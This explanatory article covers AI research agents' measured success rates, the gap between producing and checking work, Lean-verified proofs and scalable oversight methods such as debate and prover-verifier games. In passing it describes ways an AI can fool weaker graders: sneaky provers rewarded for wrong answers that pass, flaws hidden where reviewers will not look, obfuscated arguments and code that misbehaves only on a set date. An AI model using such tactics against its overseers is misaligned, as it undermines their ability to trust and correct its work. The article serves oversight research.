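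In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to assess the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had much the same outcome. Using unpublished papers prevents a model from recalling the answer. The authors knew the questions unusually well but may prefer their own approach, and two papers are too few to estimate a success rate.

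OpenAI has asked its researchers where the ideas behind its recent models came from. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports that pre-training researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said his idea had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. Several complained that agents lack "research taste". One had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

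### Success rates inside OpenAI

Benchmark builders choose tasks that they can score. OpenAI's data instead cover tasks that its researchers gave to agents because they wanted them done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of November 2026 reports how often agents completed such tasks on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
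| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success varied with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% that involved launching one, and 25% that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports success rates in broader categories for August to October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Communication seems to need more judgement than building infrastructure, yet agents succeeded at it more often, so whether work can be checked doesn't fully explain the differences. Perhaps a report on an experiment is easier to get roughly right than a piece of infrastructure, which has to work with everything around it.

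OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the September post that began the series, used an AI agent to classify the sessions by outcome, and an estimate of the time a person would need to measure difficulty. Nobody ran hidden tests on the tasks. OpenAI revised its methods for the November update. The September success rates include only tasks whose outcome the classifier could establish. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, 40 clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are uncertain. The reported rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 60%. The uncertain tasks are probably the ones that need the most judgement, so the method is weakest on the work that benchmarks already cover badly.

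A classifier can also count a plausible failure as a success. TechRadar reports that assignments that look finished sometimes contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct. If the classifier misses these mistakes, the real success rates are lower than measured.

OpenAI warns, according to Infobae, that part of the rise since March may also come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. Suppose agents always succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks. If monitoring grows from 10% to 40% of delegated tasks, the overall success rate rises from 30% to 47% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI did see agents' monitoring work grow notably between January and August.

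A change in the mix of tasks can also hide progress. Researchers had begun to give agents higher-level work, which would lower the success rate if those tasks are harder than others of the same length. Grouping tasks by how long they take a person only partly solves this, since two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. OpenAI could calculate a success rate for each kind of work and combine the rates with the same weights every month. It could also give current agents a sample of the requests that researchers made in March.

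### When half the attempts fail

A 46% success rate can be very useful or nearly useless, depending on how long it takes to find the failures. Suppose a job would take a researcher *t* hours, the agent succeeds with probability *p*, and instructing the agent and checking its work takes *c* hours. If the researcher catches every failure and then does the job from scratch, the agent saves time on average when

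p × t > c

If an agent succeeds at a three-hour job 46% of the time, it saves the researcher an average of 1.38 hours per job, before subtracting the time spent instructing the agent and checking its work. The researcher comes out almost an hour ahead if instructing and checking take half an hour, but loses about seven minutes if they take an hour and a half. This calculation leaves out failures that nobody catches, which can do far more harm than the loss of three hours' work.

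OpenAI's researchers evidently find the agents worth using. OpenAI reports that when researchers were asked what they would trade to keep the agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. In another internal survey, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to help from a mid-career engineer equipped with a 2024 model. These choices were hypothetical, and the researchers work for a company that sells the agents, so their behaviour is better evidence. Several teams held office hours for colleagues with technical problems, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them.

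Much of this use also involves human help. In the September data, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. An agent that needs a correction halfway through may still save its user most of a day, but its success doesn't show that it could do the task alone.

### Minutes at work and hours on benchmarks

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam argues that benchmarks badly overstate what agents can do at work. He calculates 80% time horizons from data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of agents, and gets about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. He then estimates the horizons he would expect from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Among the models METR has tested, the 80% horizon roughly doubles with every five points on the index. The expected horizons are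 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

The OpenAI figure already includes an adjustment in the agents' favour. Naam raised the success rates because some requests are ambiguous or impossible and the agents' tools sometimes fail. He says uncertainty about the size of the adjustment doesn't change his conclusions much.

An 80% horizon is very sensitive to such failures, though. Suppose an agent has a four-hour horizon at 50% and a 35-minute horizon at 80% on METR's curve with β = 0.5, and 15% of requests then fail whatever the agent does. To succeed at 80% of all requests, it has to complete 94% of the others, so its 80% horizon shrinks to about five minutes. Its 50% horizon falls only to about two hours and 25 minutes. The five-minute figure is a fair description of the service an employer gets, because vague requests and broken tools affect the employer too, but it understates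 the agent's ability.

The benchmark side of the comparison is partly a projection. A horizon 33 times as long as the 16-minute OpenAI figure would be about nine hours. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart that Naam reproduces is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 15 times the OpenAI figure. Later models are stronger, so the multiple for October is probably higher than 15, but nobody has measured it.

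The most important reply to Naam is that the two sides may use different units. METR times skilled people who are new to the code, while a company's task times may describe staff who know it well. Naam accepts that an expert could be as much as ten times faster, and says that this still leaves a large gap. When Kwa and colleagues compared contractors with maintainers on METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. Dividing Naam's ratios by these factors gives:

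| Contractor's time compared with an insider's | Remaining gap, OpenAI | Remaining gap, Google |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 6.6 | 8.2 |
| 10 times | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| 18 times | 1.8 | 2.3 |

Different units could therefore account for most of the gap, though probably not all of it. The division is valid only if the companies' estimates describe an insider's time. If OpenAI's estimates describe a competent newcomer's time, the ratio remains 33.

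Naam's second claim, that the gap is growing, doesn't depend on the units as long as the conversion factor stays the same. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. The success rates for March and October allow a rough check. Fitting METR's curve to the two rates for each month, and placing each group of tasks at the geometric middle of its range (2.8 and 5.7 hours), gives these horizons:

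| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than the 131-day doubling time METR measured on its own tasks, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. The same four success rates could therefore be used to support either a forecast of rapid progress or scepticism about it. The 80% figures are extrapolations to tasks much shorter than those in the data, and the changing mix of tasks could affect both columns. But the pattern makes sense if agents are getting better at long tasks while a fairly constant share of all requests fails for reasons unrelated to length.

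Naam has comparable data from only two companies, and Google's data covers a single period, so Google's can't show a trend. Researchers could measure the difference in units directly by timing a company's staff and METR's contractors on the same tasks. They could also have the staff who made each request judge the result, which would show how often work the classifier marked as successful was usable.

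## When can work be checked by someone who could not have done it?

OpenAI's researchers can judge much of their agents' work because they could have done it themselves. A grader without that skill needs a way to check the work that is easier than doing it. Such checks exist for only some claims, and the most precise research on which ones comes from computer science.

### Finding an answer and checking one

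Someone looking for the prime factors of 8,633 may have to try 23 primes before reaching 89. Checking the answer, 89 and 97, takes one multiplication. The gap between the work of finding factors and the work of checking them widens quickly as numbers get larger. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the example of the product of two 1,000-digit primes. A computer can check the proposed factors in a split second, but finding them is practically impossible.

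Factoring belongs to a class of problems called NP, in which every correct "yes" answer has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that some problems in NP can't be solved quickly. Because NP includes only problems whose correct "yes" answers are easy to check, this can't show that checking is easier than producing in general, though people often cite it as a reason to think so.

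Suppose a workshop has to divide 60 jobs between two identical machines, and somebody proposes a schedule that finishes in 41 hours. Anyone can confirm the 41 hours by adding up the jobs on each machine. Confirming that no schedule is faster can be much harder. There are 2⁵⁹ ways to divide the jobs, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need about 18 years to try them all. Cleverer methods need far less time, and sometimes the total length of the jobs settles the question. If the jobs add up to 82 hours, two machines can't finish in under 41. But if they add up to 80, somebody has to rule out every faster schedule, which may take as much work as finding the best one.

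Producing a 41-hour schedule proves that one exists, but proving that it is the best requires ruling out every alternative. Much of what a customer wants to know about an agent's work is hard to check for the same reason, such as whether the code is free of security holes or whether a report omits anything important.

### Leike and Wentworth on a million lines of code

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, thinks that evaluation is generally easier than generation. Leike (2022) gave this as one of five reasons for optimism about keeping AI systems under human control. In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he applies it to a codebase written by a language model. People are bad at finding subtle bugs, so they can't evaluate the code reliably. But if a second model points out a possible bug, a person can check whether it is real much more easily than they could have found it.

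John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, disagrees. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he traces a large difference between his outlook and that of the researcher Paul Christiano to this question. If checking is easy, people can delegate almost anything, including to systems they don't understand. Wentworth's counterexample is a program that eventually stops. Such a program is trivial to write, but Alan Turing proved that no method can decide, for every program, whether it will stop.

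A customer can refuse any program whose behaviour isn't clear and ask for a simpler one. Graders of agents' work can do the same, and probably should. This doesn't help when the work only looks simple because its author, by accident or on purpose, has put the flaw where nobody will look.

Both positions are partly right about a project like the Bun rewrite, with its million lines of new code. Leike's principle holds for each bug that an AI reviewer reports. The Rust memory error, for example, was easy to confirm once the second instance of Claude had described it. But the principle doesn't help the person in charge decide when to stop looking. Suppose the code contains ten serious flaws and the reviewers have a 90% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance that they find all ten is 35%. If they have a 99% chance of finding each flaw, it rises to 90%. A reviewer can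 also report nothing when the code has flaws, so reviewers have a false pass rate like any other grader.

How much this matters depends on the damage a remaining flaw can do. The Bun rewrite was still valuable despite 19 regressions because programmers could fix them afterwards. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives a large social network's website as an example of work that takes engineers years but is quick to check. A visitor can quickly check the pages they open, but won't see a security hole that lets an attacker copy every customer's private messages, and that hole may do more damage than the rest of the site is worth.

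Leike left open how much easier code is to evaluate than to write when the reviewer can't run it, for instance because it might be malicious. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, he says researchers are still working "on easy mode" because current models aren't really superhuman yet.

### What a proof checker checks

A formal proof can establish that a claim holds in every case. Lean, the language used for the Erdős conjectures, has a small core program called the kernel, which accepts a proof only if each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier theorems by fixed rules. The check is the same whether a professor or a language model wrote the proof, and however many wrong attempts came before it.

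To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, the author first has to define "even", say as twice some whole number. If *a* = 2*k* and *b* = 2*m*, then *a* + *b* = 2(*k* + *m*), and the kernel confirms that this follows from the rules of arithmetic. If the author had carelessly defined "even" as four times some whole number, the same argument would work with a 4 in place of the 2. The kernel would accept the proof, which is valid, but the theorem would be about multiples of four.

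People therefore still have to read the definitions and the theorem's statement. A wrong condition can even make a theorem apply to nothing. For example, any claim about "every prime between 24 and 28" is true, because there are no such primes.

People checking a Lean proof also have to check what it assumes. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a guide by the software company noze, lists the three axioms behind Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. Roughly, they are that equivalent statements are equal, that one can choose an element from anything non-empty, and that one can treat equivalent objects as the same. An author who declared the desired theorem as a fourth axiom could "prove" it in one line. Lean also accepts the placeholder "sorry" in place of a missing proof, so a finished proof must not depend on it. A single command lists every axiom that a theorem relies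 on. Some other shortcuts hand part of the checking to Lean's compiler, so people have to trust more software.

Faulty claimed proofs usually change the theorem's statement or assume extra axioms. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive*, a user describes pointing out these faults to people who claim proofs, and recommends "challenge files" that state the theorem in advance, using only Mathlib. A tool called Comparator can then check whether a submission proves exactly that statement, so people have very little to read, however long the proof is.

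### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. The average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

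Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have Lean proofs. If each family has one main result, about 216 depend on human readers. OpenAI warned that results without a Lean proof could contain errors. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts after a reader or author found a wrong sign in a proof, a kind of mistake that Lean's kernel catches but a tired referee can miss. It also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair the argument.

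The other 58% are hard to grade because few people know enough to read them. OpenAI had the same problem in February with ten research-level questions, and wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Reviewing hundreds of manuscripts at once will occupy a large share of the available experts. International Business Times reports in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* that the independent advisory group OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings.

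Lean cannot check some claims about the release. OpenAI said that one agent produced nearly every paper from a single prompt. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland recommends treating this as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results. The correctness of a theorem also doesn't show that its ideas are new. In August, OpenAI had published ten earlier results with Lean proofs in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly.

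### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function, ζ(*s*). For numbers *s* with a real part above 1, this is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and mathematicians extend it to other complex numbers. The hypothesis is that ζ(*s*) = 0 only when *s* is −2, −4, −6 and so on, or has a real part of ½. If true, it limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be distributed.

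On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof he had developed with Claude. It has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). At the 500 lines an hour assumed earlier for code review, one person would need about 17 years of full-time work to read it.

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof. In a joint announcement quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they expressed "full confidence" that the proof is correct. They had used several checkers, including two that have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof. They ran the checks on an inert export of the proof, because ordinary Lean files can execute malicious code that might interfere with a checker.

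Sutherland published a log of his own checks. All the files compiled, and the five main theorems depended only on the three standard axioms. Two independent checkers accepted the whole proof, nanoda in 27 minutes 42 seconds and con-leche in 3 minutes 15 seconds. In a third, lean4lean, five files at first exceeded a limit on computing steps but passed after he raised it. Lean's standard kernel was still checking the complete export on 22 November, according to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026). Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

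Checking that the statement is the right one is as important as checking the proof. Alpöge proved the version already in Mathlib. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described that version 20 months earlier, so nobody can have adjusted it to suit the proof. Two comparison tools confirmed that the statement Alpöge proved matches the one in Mathlib. Sutherland also tested whether the result could be used to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. This is a good way to catch a faulty definition, because a version that was accidentally too weak would probably not imply them. The other main theorems cover a generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, but not the broader versions.

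Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* concludes that the proof could be wrong only if every checking program had an unnoticed bug. A mistaken definition is another possible error, but many people have used Mathlib's definitions, and this one has now had a great deal of attention. It seems reasonable to regard the hypothesis as proved.

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis and still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The institute's president has since told the BBC that it has not decided whether to award the prize and that the rules date from "a pre-AI era", according to International Business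 Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Someone who knows no number theory can run con-leche, so the grader's competence hardly matters here. Alpöge didn't need to understand the whole proof either. He says he doesn't yet understand all the arguments, and the Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human fully does. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, a statement of principles by mathematicians, values proofs for understanding as well as certainty, and the checkers supplied only certainty. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, mathematicians also learned of a rival 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. He had shared it with colleagues months before, and they are still working through it.

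Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the Lean proof to 76,000 lines, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI. At 500 lines an hour, reading it would take about four weeks, although understanding a proof surely takes longer than reviewing ordinary code.

Most work lacks the precise statement that made this possible. A company that orders an app would have to write down, in a formal language, everything the app should and shouldn't do, which could take as long as writing the app. If the list omits a security requirement, a proof that the app satisfies the list doesn't show that the app meets that requirement. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk on AI safety, argues that conventional software that people can verify is unlikely to match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so formal verification won't cover some systems.

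### Experiments, forecasts and contests

A grader who can't prove that something works can often test it. METR's researchers didn't need to understand why an agent's change made the NanoGPT training run faster, because they could repeat the run 40 times and measure it. If a program runs 1,000 times without failing, and the runs are a fair sample of its future use, its failure rate is probably below 0.3% (about 3 divided by the number of runs). But an experiment only shows what happened under the conditions tested, so a program written to misbehave on a certain date could pass all 1,000 runs. Some experiments are also too dangerous or expensive to run just to grade a proposal.

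Other claims have to wait for events. A grader who knows nothing about elections can score an agent's election forecasts once the votes are in. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). If an event's true probability is *p* and the forecast is *f*, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The second term is zero only when *f* equals *p*, so an agent gets the best expected score by reporting what it believes. But luck can hide a difference in accuracy until many events have been scored. Suppose every event has a true probability of 70%, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 80%. Their expected scores are 0.21 and 0.22, and it takes about 340 independent events for that difference to reach twice its standard error.

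A good record on forecasts for next month may be weak evidence of accuracy on forecasts for ten years ahead, and a grader can't wait ten years to check those. If the forecast is about whether a system is safe to release, the outcome becomes known only after the release decision.

Contests give faster results. A series of games shows which player is stronger against those opponents under those rules, but not how far either is from perfect play. The method works only when nobody disputes the result. If experts have to decide which of two business plans won, the grader is again relying on their judgement.

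Some work that can't be checked by proof can be checked by a contest. For example, one agent can write a program and another can try to break into it. A non-expert can recognize a successful break-in, because the attacker can show the stolen file. A failed attempt shows only that this attacker found no way in with this budget. Debate between AI systems also uses competition to help a weaker judge.

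### Answers that contradict each other

A grader who can't tell whether an answer is right may still notice that two answers contradict each other. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) uses such contradictions to test models on chess positions, forecasts and legal decisions, where the right answer is either beyond human ability to determine or unavailable.

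Researchers found contradictions in the outputs of a chess engine, GPT-4 and an AI judge. The chess engine gave opposite evaluations to equivalent positions. GPT-4 forecast that sports records would move back and forth, though the record time for a race can only fall. The AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers had added a felony to the defendant's criminal record. Spotting these errors takes no skill at chess and no legal training.

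A contradiction between an agent's answers proves that at least one is wrong, and sometimes shows the minimum size of the error. If an agent gives a 60% chance that a bill will pass and, asked separately, a 50% chance that it won't, the two add up to 110% instead of 100%. At least one of them must be off by five points or more, though the check doesn't reveal which.

Consistent answers are much weaker evidence of correctness. A chess engine that rated every position as equal would never contradict itself, and neither would an agent with a coherent but false theory of the economy. Training could weaken the evidence further, because a model rewarded for agreeing with itself may learn to repeat its errors more reliably.

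### Choosing a research direction

A grader cannot use any of these checks to decide whether a research team should pursue one idea rather than another. There is no theorem to prove, and the grader would have to establish that the chosen idea is better than the alternatives. This is like establishing that a schedule is the best possible, except that the alternatives cannot all be listed as they can for a schedule.

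Alpöge's work on the Riemann hypothesis involved such choices. He began in earnest on 6 October and tried several approaches, including one on 20 October that focused on the distribution of primes. The breakthrough came on 15 November. Lean could verify the resulting proof, but he could not have used it on 14 November to decide whether to continue or try something else.

Even after the outcome is known, a grader may not be able to tell which research direction was better. Suppose one direction has a 30% chance of success and another has a 10% chance, and a team tries each once. Both fail 63% of the time. Only 27% of the time does the better direction succeed and the worse one fail, and 7% of the time the reverse happens. Repeating the comparison would help, but researchers can rarely repeat a two-year programme, whereas they can repeat an experiment on a training run hundreds of times.

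In practice, graders fall back on the opinions of experienced people, as when METR's researchers rated models' designs for new evaluations. An agent's proposal could also include forecasts, for example that a small version of the experiment will reach a certain accuracy by March. The grader could score these forecasts without understanding the field. Good scores would show that the agent can predict the results of its own experiments, but an agent can get such scores by proposing experiments that are easy to predict and that nobody needs.

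## How can AI help a weaker judge grade a stronger agent?

When no proof, experiment or contest can settle whether a piece of work is good, somebody has to judge it. Scalable oversight methods give that person help from AI models, sometimes including the model under review. They try to replace a question the judge can't answer with one the judge can. Researchers designed most of these methods for training, where the judge's verdict becomes the model's reward, but the methods can also be used to grade finished work.

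### Splitting the judgement into parts

Suppose a judge has to assess a long report that recommends buying a competitor. The judge could ask separately what the competitor owes, whether anyone is suing it, and whether its sales forecasts are plausible. The judge can split each question again until one person can answer each part in a few minutes. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) calls this approach "factored cognition", the name used by the research group Ought.

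In iterated amplification, which Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, a person splits a hard question into parts, gives them to copies of the current model, and combines the answers. Developers then train a new model to produce the combined answer directly, and the person uses copies of that model in the next cycle. If a person can combine ten answers at a time, then after three cycles one answer from the model can replace up to 1,000 small judgements.

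In recursive reward modelling, which Jan Leike and colleagues proposed the same year, the helpers evaluate work instead of answering parts of the question. Someone who wants a model to design computer chips might first train one helper to estimate how hot a chip will run and another to look for security weaknesses. The person uses the helpers' reports to score designs, and a reward model learns to predict the scores. Developers train each helper the same way, on its own easier task.

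Both methods assume that the parts are easier than the whole and that small errors don't add up. A conclusion that needs every part to be right becomes less reliable with each added part, just as a long task does with each added step. Decomposition therefore suits conclusions that hold even if a few answers are wrong, or work where somebody catches the errors along the way.

A flaw can also come from how the parts interact. In the memory bug from the Bun rewrite, handing a block of memory to a library was fine by itself, and so was Rust's automatic release of that memory. A reviewer who saw only one of these steps would have approved it.

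### Critics and checkable answers

In critique, the judge still answers the whole question, but a second model, the critic, looks for flaws in the work. The judge decides whether each reported flaw is real, and developers can reward the critic for flaws that the judge confirms. Leike proposes this for code that people can't review reliably by themselves.

The method relies on the judge recognising a real flaw once someone has pointed it out. If false objections also convince the judge, training will reward the critic for inventing them. The critic must also find the flaws that matter, and a copy of the agent may miss the same ones the agent does.

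Prover-verifier games instead train a strong model (the prover) to write solutions that a weaker model (the verifier) can check. In a version that Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2024, the prover plays two roles. In the helpful role it is rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and in the sneaky role for incorrect ones that the verifier accepts. The verifier then trains on both kinds of solution, and the cycle repeats. The verifier becomes stricter as it learns from the sneaky solutions which mistakes to look for, so the helpful prover has to write more clearly to get its solutions accepted.

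During training, someone has to know which solutions are correct. Kirchner and colleagues used school mathematics, where the answers are known. For work that nobody can grade, developers would have to hope that the model would still write checkable solutions, that people can follow the solutions that a small model can follow, and that the sneaky prover's mistakes resemble those a future agent will make.

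### A debate over a million steps

An objection can have flaws that a judge may also miss, so Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed letting two models keep answering each other. Both models answer a question, then take turns making short statements. The judge picks the winner by deciding which model said the most useful true thing. Developers would train a model by having it play this game many times against itself. Irving and his colleagues' central claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, though they say only experiments can settle this.

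In one example of a debate, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after Alice's objection might have chosen Alaska, unaware of the express service. The debate therefore continues until one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind, even if the judge felt sure earlier. Alice also can't switch to Hawaii, because she would be conceding that Bali beats Alaska. The debate follows one line of argument, so it can be short even when a full comparison of destinations would be very long.

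A disputed calculation shows how much work this can save. Suppose a program goes through 1,048,576 payments and adds each one to a running balance. Alice says the final balance is £7,310, but Bob also ran the program and got £7,300. The judge has time to check only one addition.

Alice has to state the balance after payment 524,288, halfway through. If Bob has the same figure, the mistake is in the second half. Otherwise it is in the first. They then split the disputed half in the same way. Each time, they agree on the balance at the start of the disputed stretch and disagree on the balance at the end. Since 1,048,576 is 2²⁰, they reach a single payment after 20 rounds. The balance before it was £5,115, the payment was £40, and Alice says the balance afterwards was £5,165. The judge adds the payment to the earlier balance, gets £5,155, and rules for Bob.

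If Alice had been right, Bob would have had to reject one of two correct halves in every round and would have ended up disputing a correct addition. Doubling the calculation's length adds only one round, so a billion payments would take 30 rounds. Without Bob, a judge who checked 1,000 random payments would have had about a 0.1% chance of finding the single mistake.

The judge needs to trust the list of payments, because a debate can't settle a question about evidence that either side could have faked. Bob also has to be able to run the whole calculation, and it must give the same result every time. If it involved chance, Alice and Bob could both run it honestly and still get different balances.

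### What the theorem says

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, to describe how far a debate can extend a judge's reach. They replaced the person with a polynomial-time judge, a program whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The more turns the debaters get, the harder the problems that this judge can decide:

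| What the judge sees | Class of problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | P | How long does this schedule take? |
| A proposed answer | NP | Can two machines finish these jobs in 41 hours? |
| An answer and an objection | Σ₂P | Is 41 hours the fastest possible? |
| A polynomial number of turns | PSPACE | Who wins a move-limited game of Go with perfect play? |

The third row covers the scheduling question that was hard to check in the previous section. Alice presents a 41-hour schedule and claims that no schedule is faster. Bob can refute her by presenting a 40-hour schedule, and the judge only has to add up the hours.

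By the theorem, every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play gives the right answer in a debate with polynomially many turns. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A calculation with 2¹⁰⁰ steps would take too long to run on any real computer, but if it needs little memory, perfect debaters could settle a dispute about its result in about 100 rounds.

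The theorem makes the very strong assumption that the debaters play optimally and have unlimited computing power. If a 40-hour schedule exists, an optimal Bob will always find it, but a real Bob might search for years without success, and the judge would then wrongly rule for Alice. The theorem therefore shows that a weak judge need not limit what a debate can settle, but it doesn't show that real debaters would reach the right answer. Irving and colleagues describe the comparison with complexity classes as an analogy and say that the method needs extensive testing with people before anyone trusts it.

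### Debaters with limited computing power

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debate protocols in which the honest debater no longer needs unlimited computing power. The honest debater does little more work than solving the problem requires, and wins even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant no matter how long the calculation is.

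In one debate protocol between two AI debaters, Alice and Bob, Alice writes out every step. Bob names one step that he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The judge can also question fresh copies of the debaters that haven't seen the debate, which is called cross-examination. A debater that lies then has to keep its story consistent across copies that can't communicate.

People's judgements differ, so another protocol has the debaters predict how many people would agree with a judgement. In the paper's example, Alice reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves one out because of a flaw in its method. She must also estimate the share of people who would agree about the flaw, say three-quarters. If Bob disputes her estimate, raters consider the flaw themselves, and Alice wins if the share who agree with her is close enough to her estimate.

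A constant number of judgements can still be large, although checking one step is enough when people always agree. The number grows with the square of K, a measure of how much small changes in people's opinions change the final answer. Even when K is 1, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million ratings of the disputed question (192 × 150² × ln 100). The proof evidently wasn't designed to keep this number down, and a practical version could surely use far fewer.

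More fundamentally, these theorems cover only arguments that people could have checked in full, given enough time. The judge doesn't have to read the whole argument, but the debaters still have to produce one that people could read, which may be impossible for the ideas of a system far more capable than any person. However, a second debater may not always be necessary. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops protocols in which a single prover convinces the judge about calculations that use an outside source such as human judgement.

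### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Writing out the full argument for a large piece of software would mean documenting how and why every part works. In recursive debate, the debaters expand only the part in dispute, as Alice and Bob did with the payments. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might work in code review. The reviewing model says that a function returns a wrong value, and the coding model defends the function by tracing through it. The reviewer then disputes one call to a library, and the coder points to the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one in use. A judge who has read none of the code can check which version is installed.

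This works only if the reviewer can locate the fault. In 2020, Beth Barnes described how a dishonest debater can prevent that by making an argument with a flaw that neither debater can find. Researchers call this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

Suppose Alice claims that a number is prime when it is really the product of two enormous primes. Bob can show that it isn't prime with a fast test that doesn't reveal the factors. Alice ignores the test and argues by decomposition, dividing the possible factors into ten ranges and claiming that none contains a factor. Both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false, but Bob can't tell which without factoring the number, which is practically impossible. He picks a range at random, Alice splits it into ten more, and the chance that his range contains a factor shrinks with every round.

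Here, the judge could use Bob's fast test. In most disputes no such test exists, and Bob can tell the judge only that a long argument must contain a mistake somewhere. A dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound argument. Alice can win with false arguments if the judge accepts any in which nobody can locate a flaw, but Bob can defeat true ones if the judge rejects whatever he objects to.

### Letting Bob be unsure

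In prover-estimator debate, Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, still splits her claim into smaller claims, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's probability is too low or too high. The debaters repeat the process on that claim until they reach one that a person can judge. If Alice is right about the direction of Bob's error, she gains in proportion to the error, and if she is wrong, she loses. Bob's score is the negative of hers.

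Suppose there are ten smaller claims, and the judge can check whichever one Alice picks. Bob gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. If Alice says this is too low, she gains 0.1 when the claim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false.

| What is true | What Alice does | Her average gain |
|---|---|---|
| One claim is false and she doesn't know which | Picks any claim and says "too low" | 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0 |
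| One claim is false and she knows which | Picks it and says "too high" | 0.9 |
| All ten are true and she knows it | Picks any claim and says "too low" | 0.1 |

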